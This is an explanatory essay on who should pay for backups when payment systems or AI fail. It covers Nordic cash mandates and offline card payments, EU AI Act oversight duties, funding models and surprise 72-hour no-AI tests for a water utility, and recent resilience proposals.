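Each cash sale costs more to handle as fewer people use cash, because much of the cost is fixed. A shop with 100,000 sales a year might pay $4,000 for a safe, a cash till and regular collections, plus 5 cents for each cash sale.

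| Share of sales in cash | Cash sales a year | Total cost of taking cash | Cost per cash sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40,000 | $6,000 | $0.15 |
| 10% | 10,000 | $4,500 | $0.45 |
| 3% | 3,000 | $4,150 | $1.38 |

Suppose the shop stops taking cash at 3%, and nine out of ten cash sales switch to cards. The shop loses the other 300 sales, worth $1,500 if it earns $5 on each. It saves $4,150 on cash handling, so it gains $2,650 before card fees on the sales that switched. But its decision makes cash less useful to everyone else. People carry fewer notes, collection vans serve fewer shops on each round, and other shops have more reason to stop taking cash too.

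If the law makes every shop accept cash, this shop can cover the cost by charging about 4 cents more per sale. Card users pay most of it, and in return they have another way to buy food when their cards stop working.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made Nordic governments take the possibility of electronic payments failing more seriously. During the power cut across Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, many card terminals stopped working, but people with cash could still buy things in shops that stayed open.

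Norway strengthened consumers' right to pay cash on 1 October 2024. They can now pay cash for purchases of up to 20,000 kroner at almost any staffed shop or other fixed business premises, and the authorities can fine businesses that refuse. Vending machines and unstaffed shops are exempt. Banks must also have a way to meet a jump in demand for cash if electronic payments fail.

Since 2021, Sweden has required its largest banks to ensure that no more than 0.3% of the population lives over 25 kilometres from a place to withdraw cash. They must also provide places where businesses can deposit their takings. In December 2024, a government inquiry proposed requiring some public bodies and businesses to accept cash. The Riksbank supported the proposal and wanted people to be able to buy essential goods with cash.

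A country whose shops accept cash every day may still be unable to rely on it suddenly. If cash makes up 3% of payments and every card fails, it would take about 33 times as much cash to keep sales normal. Cash machines can't supply it if the same power cut or network fault has stopped them. Swedish authorities therefore advise people to keep some cash at home, so households also pay for part of the backup.

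### Card payments without a connection

Both countries are also preparing ways to pay by card when the network is down. In an offline payment, the card's chip and the shop's terminal check the card and the customer's PIN. The terminal stores the payment and sends it to the bank when the connection returns. Customers can pay by card as usual, and the shop does not need a large supply of banknotes.

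During an offline payment, neither the terminal nor the card can check whether the customer still has money in the account, so someone has to bear the risk that the payment will fail. If one offline payment in 100 fails and the average purchase is $40, the expected loss is 40 cents per payment. A shop that thinks this is too much will refuse offline sales unless the customer's bank guarantees them. A limit on each purchase reduces losses but may prevent a family from buying a week's food.

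Norway's national debit card system, BankAxept, already has an offline fallback. In Sweden, the Riksbank worked with banks, card companies and retailers, aiming to enable offline card payments for essentials such as food, medicine and fuel by 1 July 2026. Card issuers and terminal owners pay for much of the preparation. Offline card payments still need terminals with power, and a fault in the terminals' software could also stop them. Cash is therefore a useful addition even if offline payments work well.

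### The objection from shops and banks

Retail and banking associations in both countries object that their governments are making them pay for national preparedness. A shop gains little from taking cash in normal times, and doing so puts its staff at greater risk of robbery. The associations argue that if fallbacks are meant to keep the country running during a war, taxpayers should fund them like other defence spending.

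Part of this objection is convincing. A small village shop may need the same safe and cash collections as a busy supermarket, so a general duty costs it more per customer. Online shops have no cash to handle, which lets them undercut shops in town. The Swedish duty on banks also leaves out smaller banks. Taxes would spread the cost across everyone who benefits, including people who shop mainly online.

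The argument is weaker for ordinary payment failures. Banks and shops saved money when they gave up cash, while their customers lost a fallback. Requiring banks and shops to maintain part of that fallback makes them take account of a loss they had passed on to others. Banks also earn money from payments and have more control than taxpayers over how reliable payments are. The industry could reasonably pay for a basic cash service, and taxpayers for the extra capacity that only a war would require. Central banks already pay to print notes and keep reserves of them.

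### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act also requires backups, but this rule applies mainly to the companies that develop AI systems. The Act's strictest requirements cover high-risk systems, including AI that assesses whether a person can get a loan, and AI safety components in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The developer may achieve this with "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". Article 14 requires a design that lets people monitor the system, override its output and stop it safely. The developer must also account for people's tendency to rely too much on a machine.

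These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Under an amendment that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Act's list, such as credit scoring and water supply. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts and medical devices.

The organisation that uses the system has fewer duties. It must follow the developer's instructions, assign trained and competent people to oversee the AI, and suspend its use if it appears dangerous. The water utility in the first section must therefore have someone who can switch off the AI, but the Act does not require it to employ enough people to run the plant for a week afterwards. The developer could meet part of its redundancy duty with a second copy of the same model, which might make the same mistake.

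Other EU laws fill some of this gap. DORA requires a bank to plan for the loss of its systems, whether or not they use AI, and separate laws require utilities and other essential services to have continuity plans. These laws still leave organisations much of the choice of fallback, so a plan to switch to a second AI supplier may satisfy a regulator without providing a non-AI fallback.

### How mandates fail

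A firm can comply on paper and still be unprepared. KPMG (2026) surveyed 150 British banking executives and found that 93% believed they could keep their business running through a large-scale AI disruption. But 26% had never tested a failure of their AI systems, and another 47% had tested only one scenario. KPMG sells advice on such risks, and some of the banks may use little AI in essential services. Even so, testing one scenario can't justify much confidence, because an AI system could fail in many ways.

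Written plans take little effort, while a realistic test takes up staff time and may disrupt customers. Managers therefore have a reason to choose a scenario they expect to pass. A bank might assume that its AI fails on a quiet day, when all its experienced staff are available and its suppliers can be reached. Waymo's remote workers could probably have passed a test under similarly easy conditions.

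Mandates also tend to favour large firms. If documentation and testing cost any bank £2 million a year, that is 10 pence per customer for a bank with 20 million customers and £20 for one with 100,000. DORA has simpler rules for some small firms, which reduces this disadvantage but leaves their customers with less protection. To comply, small banks may also rent systems from the same few large suppliers. This may make each bank's service more reliable, but a failure at one supplier could stop every bank that relies on it.

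Regulators have trouble telling a good fallback from a bad one. British banks set their own tolerances and run most of their own tests. The cloud companies that Britain designated submit annual self-assessments, according to Linklaters (2026). These documents help regulators ask questions, but the firms that write them know far more about the systems than the regulators do.

Regulators have an incentive to set rules for things they can measure. Sweden can calculate how far people live from a cash machine, but that distance does not show whether the machine would have enough notes in a crisis. An inspector can check in a minute whether a Norwegian shop takes cash. A regulator that wanted to test whether a bank could process a day's payments without its main system would have to ask the bank to switch that system off, and customers would suffer if the fallback failed.

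## Comparing the ways to pay for a non-AI fallback

People who pay for a backup struggle to tell whether it works, much as bank regulators do, so the table of the eight cases covers testing as well as funding.

| Backup | Who paid | Who gained | Testing beforehand | How it performed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota's stock of chips | Toyota, and perhaps its suppliers | Toyota, its suppliers and car buyers | Little needed, because chips keep for years | Kept production going until the second half of 2021 |
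| PJM's spare power stations | Electricity customers | Everyone on the grid | Ratings reflected average breakdowns, not extreme cold | Nearly a quarter of capacity failed in December 2022, but PJM avoided blackouts |
| American and Finnish mask stocks | American taxpayers, Finnish energy users | Hospital staff, patients and the public | Masks in both stocks passed their expiry dates | The American stock was far too small; Finland's old respirators still met one standard |
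| Loran-C | American taxpayers | A few remaining users, and potentially anyone relying on GPS | The signal ran daily, but few people had receivers | Closed in 2010 without ever having to replace GPS |
| Waymo's remote workers | Waymo, with free help from the city | Passengers and other road users | Coped with ordinary evenings; the emergency phone line failed in June 2025 | Fell behind in the December 2025 blackout |
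| Second airline pilot | Airlines, and passengers through fares | Passengers | Regular simulator checks | Saved a Lufthansa flight in 2024; all three pilots lacked the needed practice on an Air France flight in 2009 |
| Technicians who repair crashed computers | CrowdStrike's customers | Those firms and their own customers | Practice on ordinary faults | About 99% of machines ran again after ten days |
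| Cash | Shops and banks, and customers through prices | Anyone buying essentials when cards fail | Daily use, but for few sales | Worked in shops that stayed open in the 2025 Iberian power cut |

### How the eight backups differ

Toyota's chips were the easiest backup to maintain. An auditor can find expired respirators by reading the date on the box, but no similar mark shows that a plant operator's skill has faded.

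A funder can buy chips, spare pumps or a manual control panel with a single grant, but operator training needs funding every year because skills start to fade when it stops. Somebody also has to check every year that the operators still have those skills.

Several of the backups, including Waymo's remote workers and the corporate technicians, were large enough to handle ordinary failures but too small to handle simultaneous ones. A funder who judges a backup by its record on ordinary days will therefore tend to buy too little capacity.

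The owner's share of the loss also varied. The water utility in the first section would bear 30 cents of each dollar of damage, while CrowdStrike may owe Delta only about one cent per dollar. The utility is a hard case in other respects, because its fallback depends on skill and its AI supplier may serve many other utilities.

### Six ways to fund the water utility's fallback

In the last version of the water utility example, the fallback costs $2 million a year, and the AI system has a 0.8% yearly chance of a failure that would cause $400 million in damage. The fallback saves the utility an expected $0.96 million a year and everyone else $2.24 million, so the utility needs $1.04 million a year from outside. Suppose the utility has 500,000 customers.

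| Method | Who pays each year | Who may gain too much | What someone must check | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy on water customers | Customers, $2.08 each | A utility that would have kept the fallback anyway | How the utility spends the money | The money continues after the skill has gone |
| Capacity payment | Customers or taxpayers, $1.04m | Utilities with cheaper fallbacks | Whether the plant can run without AI | The utility passes an easy test |
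| Mandate, with costs added to bills | Customers, $4 each | The utility's owners, by $0.96m | Whether the plant can run without AI | The utility complies only on paper |
| Liability for the full loss | The utility, which would spend up to $3.2m | Customers who could have protected themselves cheaply | The cause and size of the damage | The utility can't pay the whole claim |
| Reserve team shared by five utilities | Each utility, $1.1m in all, with $0.14m from outside | Utilities that neglect their own staff | Whether the team knows every plant | Several plants fail together |
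| Charge on AI suppliers | Suppliers, and then utilities through prices | Suppliers whose risk officials underestimate | The chance of failure and each utility's fallback | Nobody can estimate the risk well |

A levy of $2.08 is a good bargain for customers if most of the outside losses would fall on them, because the fallback saves outsiders an expected $4.48 per customer. An equal charge would still be unfair to households, because a hospital or a food factory would lose far more in a failure. Charging by the volume of water used would correct part of this. But a levy only raises the money and doesn't ensure that the fallback is maintained. Finland had a levy and its masks still went out of date, so payments to the utility need conditions.

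A capacity payment supplies those conditions, because the utility earns it by being ready to run without AI. But the price is hard to set. Suppose a state has ten utilities of this size. Five need $1.04 million each, three have cheaper fallbacks and need $0.4 million each, and two would keep their fallbacks without payment. Paying all ten $1.04 million costs $10.4 million, which is $4 million more than necessary. Officials could negotiate with each utility separately, but each would have a reason to exaggerate its costs.

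Grid operators already buy one kind of fallback this way. Most power stations need outside electricity to restart after a complete blackout, so operators pay certain stations to be able to start without it, a service called black start, and require them to prove it in tests. Even so, several black-start stations in Texas had trouble during the freeze of February 2021, when the cold that threatened the grid also affected them.

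A mandate can get the fallback built without a separate fund if the regulator lets the utility recover the cost through its bills. *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024), by the US president's science advisers (PCAST), recommends that CISA work with local utility commissions, especially for water and electricity, to make sure owners invest in resilience. These commissions set the prices of many private utilities. If a commission adds the whole $2 million to bills, the utility's owners pay nothing for a fallback that saves them $0.96 million a year. The commission could avoid this by adding only $1.04 million, if it could estimate the owners' share.

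Commissions' pricing rules may also favour the wrong kind of fallback. The rules usually let private utilities earn a profit on equipment but only recover their spending on wages and training. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued in 1962 that such rules lead firms to buy too much equipment. A utility could therefore prefer a $10 million backup control room to yearly drills, even if the drills would do more to keep water flowing.

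A uniform mandate would cost small utilities much more per customer. Most of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States serve fewer than 3,300 people. If a basic fallback cost $150,000 a year, a town with 1,000 connections would pay $150 per connection. Participants in a 2024 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wanted operators with few resources to get more help, including money and staff. A regulator could also exempt plants that staff still run by hand, since those staff already have the skill the mandate would protect.

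Under full liability, the utility would bear the whole $400 million loss, so it would buy the fallback without outside money. But if its assets or a legal cap limit its loss to $200 million, the fallback is worth only $1.6 million a year to it, and it would not buy it. The limit would have to exceed $250 million for the utility to buy the fallback.

Liability is also weaker in this industry because most Americans get their water from publicly owned utilities, which have no shareholders to bear a loss. Damages would come from reserves, higher bills or taxes, so many of the people who received compensation would also be paying for it. The threat of liability could still influence managers who fear a scandal, but its strength would depend more on politics than on the size of the claim.

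Utilities could save a lot of money by sharing a standby crew. Suppose a utility spends $0.8 million of the fallback's cost on older controls and drills for its own staff, and $1.2 million on a standby crew. Five utilities could share a somewhat larger crew for $1.5 million, or $0.3 million each. Each utility would then spend $1.1 million in total, and the outside contribution would fall to 28 cents per customer.

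Sharing one crew among five plants works well as long as failures are independent. If one plant needs the crew for a week, the chance that one of the other four fails during that week is about 0.06%. But if all five use the same AI supplier, one fault could stop every plant, and the crew could cover only one. If the other four would then have no protection, separate crews are worth their extra cost once more than about 35% of failures affect all five plants.

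American water utilities already lend each other staff and equipment through mutual-aid networks after storms and other emergencies. CSET recommended expanding such arrangements for AI-related risks. Pumps, pipes and source water differ between plants, though, so a visiting operator needs practice at each site. A visiting team should include people from outside the region, or from utilities with a different AI supplier.

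A charge on AI suppliers could target the shared failures that a reserve team can't handle. Officials might charge a supplier the expected outside loss, $2.24 million a year, for each utility that has no tested fallback. The supplier would save money by paying the utility's $1.04 million shortfall instead. If the supplier halved its failure rate to 0.4%, the charge would fall to $1.12 million and the shortfall would rise to $1.52 million, so it would prefer to pay the charge. That is the right outcome because the fallback would then save society only $1.6 million and cost $2 million.

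These calculations assume that officials know the failure rate. A supplier with a short, failure-free record could claim a rate of 0.1%, and nobody could disprove it. A utility might also run a freely available model on its own computers, which would leave no supplier to charge. The simplest alternative, a flat fee on all AI services, would make online shops pay for a danger that comes mainly from utilities.

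### A test of 72 hours without AI

Most of these methods need somebody to check whether the fallback works before the AI system fails. Liability is an exception because a fallback can be judged after the failure, though an insurer covering that liability still has to check beforehand. Some writers on AI safety proposed a standard in 2026 under which an institution should be able to show that it can run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and at short notice.

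A water utility would first write down the conditions that require staff to take control from the AI, such as implausible sensor readings, pumps that speed up and slow down for no reason, chlorine outside set limits, or signs that an intruder has reached the AI system. CISA and its partners already recommend thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. Operators should also be able to act on a suspicion, for example when a water sample conflicts with the AI's readings.

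Someone on every shift then needs the authority to switch the AI off. If the operator must reach a manager or the supplier's support desk first, the plant may lose hours when delay does the most harm. The shift supervisor can decide how long the AI stays off, and security staff can investigate the cause without a veto over urgent safety decisions.

Inspectors would measure how long staff take to reach safe manual control, meaning that water pressure and quality stay within limits with the AI off. The target might be 30 minutes for chemical dosing, where a mistake can reach customers quickly, and longer for pumping if the town's tanks hold half a day's supply. An untested estimate is likely to be optimistic, because staff may not know the normal settings that the AI has been choosing.

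The inspectors also need to know what share of operators have run the plant without AI in the past year. Seventy-two hours covers nine eight-hour shifts, so a utility can't pass by keeping its two best operators at work. Passing doesn't prove that the plant could run without AI for much longer. If the plant needs four people at a time, eight people can cover three days by working 36 hours each, but covering three months at 40 hours a week takes at least 17 people, before allowing for illness or holidays.

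Water utilities also have fewer ways to reduce service. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said that an electricity company can choose which customers to supply when capacity is short, but water systems are not designed to do this. If pressure falls too low, contaminated water can enter the pipes. During the test, a utility could postpone billing and routine maintenance and ask customers to use less water, but it would have to keep safe pressure throughout the network.

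Tests should come with little warning, because a utility that knows the date can fill its tanks, order extra chemicals and bring back a retired engineer. Inspectors should choose the day and give perhaps an hour's notice, with a right to postpone during a real emergency. Some tests should fall on a holiday or a night shift, and others should assume that the supplier cannot be reached.

A live test can do damage, so the utility should prepare for it in steps. Staff could first practise on a simulator, then run the real plant while the AI only gives advice. In the full test, the AI would be off, with engineers ready to restore it if safety required. If each live test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $20 million of damage, its expected cost is $20,000. If yearly tests raise the chance that the fallback works from 70% to 90%, they save society an expected $640,000 a year. Testing is worthwhile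 even if overtime costs a few hundred thousand dollars.

The penalty for failing an inspection has to cancel the gain from cheating. A utility that takes the $1.04 million payment but drops the fallback saves $2 million and loses $0.96 million of protection for itself, which leaves it $1.04 million a year better off than an honest utility. If inspectors come every second year on average and always catch an unprepared plant, the penalty must exceed $2.08 million to make cheating unprofitable. If they come every fifth year, it must exceed $5.2 million.

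Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a well-prepared plant fails one test in ten through bad luck, while an unprepared plant passes three in ten. With a test every second year, the penalty must then be about $3.5 million. An honest utility would expect to lose $0.17 million a year to undeserved penalties, and the capacity payment would have to rise by that amount. More accurate tests would make the fallback cheaper to fund.

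Fines work poorly on a publicly owned utility because its customers pay them. A regulator could instead forbid the AI to change anything without an operator's approval until the plant passes its test. The utility would lose some of the savings from automation, but its staff would get practice. After a test without the AI, the plant could at first use it only for advice, so that operators can compare its recommendations with their own decisions.

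### What current proposals offer

The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators of essential services to be able to cut their vital control systems off from the internet and all other networks for three months, much longer than 72 hours, while maintaining critical services. It warns that staff will probably have to do by hand any automated work that crosses between the isolated systems and other networks. It says tested plans reduce the cost of an incident, but doesn't say where the money for staff, spare equipment or drills would come from. A later guide (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises operators to test their isolation plans and prioritize investing in them.

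CISA started a similar programme in May 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *CISA's CI Fortify rewrites the disconnection playbook for critical infrastructure* describes the programme's planning baseline as weeks or months without suppliers, telecommunications links, business networks or cloud services. A utility whose AI runs in the cloud would have to operate without the AI. But a plant with an AI model on its own computers could stay isolated for three months with the AI still running the plant. Isolation drills therefore need a separate stage with the AI switched off.

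The American programme contributes public money in one way, by having CISA's staff assess some operators' plans. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the first assessments had begun as a pilot, although layoffs, retirements and forced relocations had hit the agency's regional offices hard. CISA had approval to hire 329 people for critical vacancies. Even if all of them assessed only water systems, and each completed 20 a year, assessing the country's 50,000 systems once would take more than seven years. Surprise tests on the scale described above would need state inspectors or paid private auditors.

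CISA's advice is voluntary, but it may affect who pays after a failure. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) warns that the advice sets a federal baseline that companies will find hard to ignore in later lawsuits or insurance disputes. A court might treat a utility that never practised manual operation as careless. The threat of liability would then give utilities more reason to prepare, but only up to the amount they could pay in damages.

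The most recent proposal comes from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In *Load-Bearing*, published on 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that the owners of American infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can manage the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems that they still struggle with. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving people fewer chances to intervene or reverse course.

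Pendleton and colleagues want action now, before changes become too difficult or expensive. For example, the water utility would save $2 million a year by dropping its fallback. But if rebuilding it cost $10 million and the utility had to do so within five years, it would save nothing, and its customers would have no protection in the meantime.

They also argue that the AI build-up has enough momentum to carry the cost of resilience measures. This is plausible where automation saves a lot of money. If AI control cuts the utility's costs by $5 million a year, setting aside $2 million for a fallback still leaves $3 million. A commission could require this when it approves the AI contract, while the operators who know the plant are still employed. Demanding the money ten years later would be harder, because the savings would already have gone into lower water bills.

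The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November, addresses the same problem from the side of cybersecurity. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. Some concern resilience during disruptions, and others would help operators use AI to defend their control systems. AI defences may well be worth having, since attackers use AI too, but they also add another system whose failure staff must be able to handle.

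The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026) deals more directly with operators who can't afford to prepare. Its volunteers are considering a "Day Without Internet" drill, in which staff run their service by hand, and a trade-in programme to replace equipment that no longer gets security updates. A working group is studying how prices, staffing and poor incentives leave small operators exposed. The project will publish its findings after it ends on 10 December. A trade-in programme would suit equipment, but drills would need funding every year.

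Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), an advocacy group, proposes that the government designate the AI sector itself as critical infrastructure. It argues that existing rules do not manage risks across the whole sector and that the designation would bring useful coordination. Better coordination could make AI outages rarer or shorter, but a water utility would still need its own funding for operators who can keep it running during an outage.

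### Whether a second AI system is a cheaper backup

Some of the money for fallbacks might do more good if spent on keeping AI systems running. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) treats "continuity of compute", or keeping the data centres behind important AI systems running without interruption, as a national security priority. The same reasoning could lead a water utility to buy a second AI system instead of paying people to practise working without AI.

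The second AI is often better value. Suppose it costs $0.5 million a year and works whenever the first one fails, except when a shared cause stops both. If half of all failures have a shared cause, the second AI prevents $1.6 million of expected losses a year, more than three times its cost. The remaining expected losses are also $1.6 million a year, so adding a non-AI fallback for $2 million would be wasteful.

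This assumes that shared failures do no more damage than others. They could easily do more, because neighbouring utilities may be in trouble at the same time and have no crews or bottled water to spare. If a shared failure costs $800 million instead of $400 million, the remaining expected loss is $3.2 million a year, and the non-AI fallback is worth buying as well. The fallback breaks even at $500 million per shared failure. The case for it therefore depends largely on shared failures, and a regulator should ask a utility for evidence about them before requiring a fallback.

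Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) argue in *When Not to Automate* that AI systems fail in correlated ways when conditions are new, ambiguous or hostile, and that people provide a layer whose failures are not correlated with theirs. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) make a related argument about physical infrastructure in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, where they say that AI systems built for statistical uncertainty struggle with cascading failures and crises beyond their training.

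People are not fully independent either, as the Air France crew's shared lack of practice showed. Operators who trained with one AI system could share its blind spots, and a storm that cuts power to a data centre may also stop staff from reaching the plant. Human backups add independence only if their training, information and access differ from the AI's.

A non-AI fallback can also be much cheaper than a standby crew. Conventional controllers follow fixed rules, such as starting a pump when a tank falls below a set level, and they don't lose skill through disuse. If the utility could keep such controllers, with a few trained operators, for $0.8 million a year, they would be worth adding even after the second AI had halved the expected loss, because $1.6 million of it would remain. The plant would run less efficiently for a few days, which is acceptable in an emergency. Much of the dispute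 over human and artificial backups therefore matters less for a water plant than for a service such as medical diagnosis, which simple rules can't provide.

### Which fallbacks should lapse

A utility that kept a fallback for every automated task would waste a lot of money. Suppose it uses AI to listen for leaks, and keeping a team that could search for them by hand costs $300,000 a year. If the utility has a 2% chance each year of losing the AI for long enough to matter, and the extra leaks would cost $5 million, the team saves an average of $100,000 a year. The utility should disband the team, since most leaks can wait until the AI is working again and a contractor can deal with a burst main.

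Rodríguez Arias and colleagues at the AI laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander propose a more formal way to choose. Under their protocol, a firm first checks whether automating a role brings a net benefit of at least 15%. It then scores four risks from 0 to 1: lost know-how, reduced resilience, exposure to regulation and lost public trust. If any score is 0.70 or more, or the weighted average is 0.60 or more, the firm keeps people involved in some way. Otherwise it can automate the role fully and review the decision every quarter.

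The resilience score combines three parts:

0.35 × difficulty of recovery + 0.35 × exposure to unfamiliar threats + 0.30 × dependence of other systems

In one example, a loan-approval role has no manual fallback, and three other automated systems depend on it. The role scores about 0.61 and passes. In Britain, such a role would still keep a human supervisor because it scores 0.85 for regulatory exposure. The authors set the weights by consensus within their laboratory and intended them for finance. A water regulator would need a stricter limit so that a plant with no manual fallback does not pass just because few other systems depend on it.

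The protocol also measures the share of a whole process's working time that the firm has automated, and gives a warning at 80%. Suppose AI does a plant's pumping, dosing and leak detection, which take up 90% of its working time. The warning would appear unless regulation requires human involvement in the remaining 10%. The person who does that remaining work might never have run a pump. A 72-hour drill would reveal this lack of experience even when the legal requirement has removed the warning.

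Sharma and Pursiainen take a broader approach, with four modes of oversight that depend on how complex a task is, how risky it is and how severe a failure would be. Sorting tasks this way is sensible because a utility can then focus its drills on dosing and pressure and give up manual leak searches. The sorting needs regular revision, since a task that was harmless to lose may become essential once other systems depend on it.

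Even the water plant's main fallback would stop being worth its $2 million a year if the annual chance of a failure causing $400 million in total losses fell below 0.5%. No single utility could tell a 0.5% risk from a 0.8% risk within a working lifetime, but utilities might be able to if they pooled their records. If 1,000 similar utilities reported their failures for five years, they would expect about 25 at the lower rate and 40 at the higher one. CSET found that AI had no equivalent of the established channels for sharing information about cyberattacks, and recommended using those channels for AI security too.

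Such a record would help only with failures that happen independently. A fault that could stop all 1,000 plants at once might not appear for decades, and until then the record would look excellent. A utility that wants to save money could therefore cut the fallback in stages, first replacing its own standby crew with one it shares with its neighbours. It could keep the manual valves and conventional controllers, which cost little to maintain and would be expensive to reinstall.
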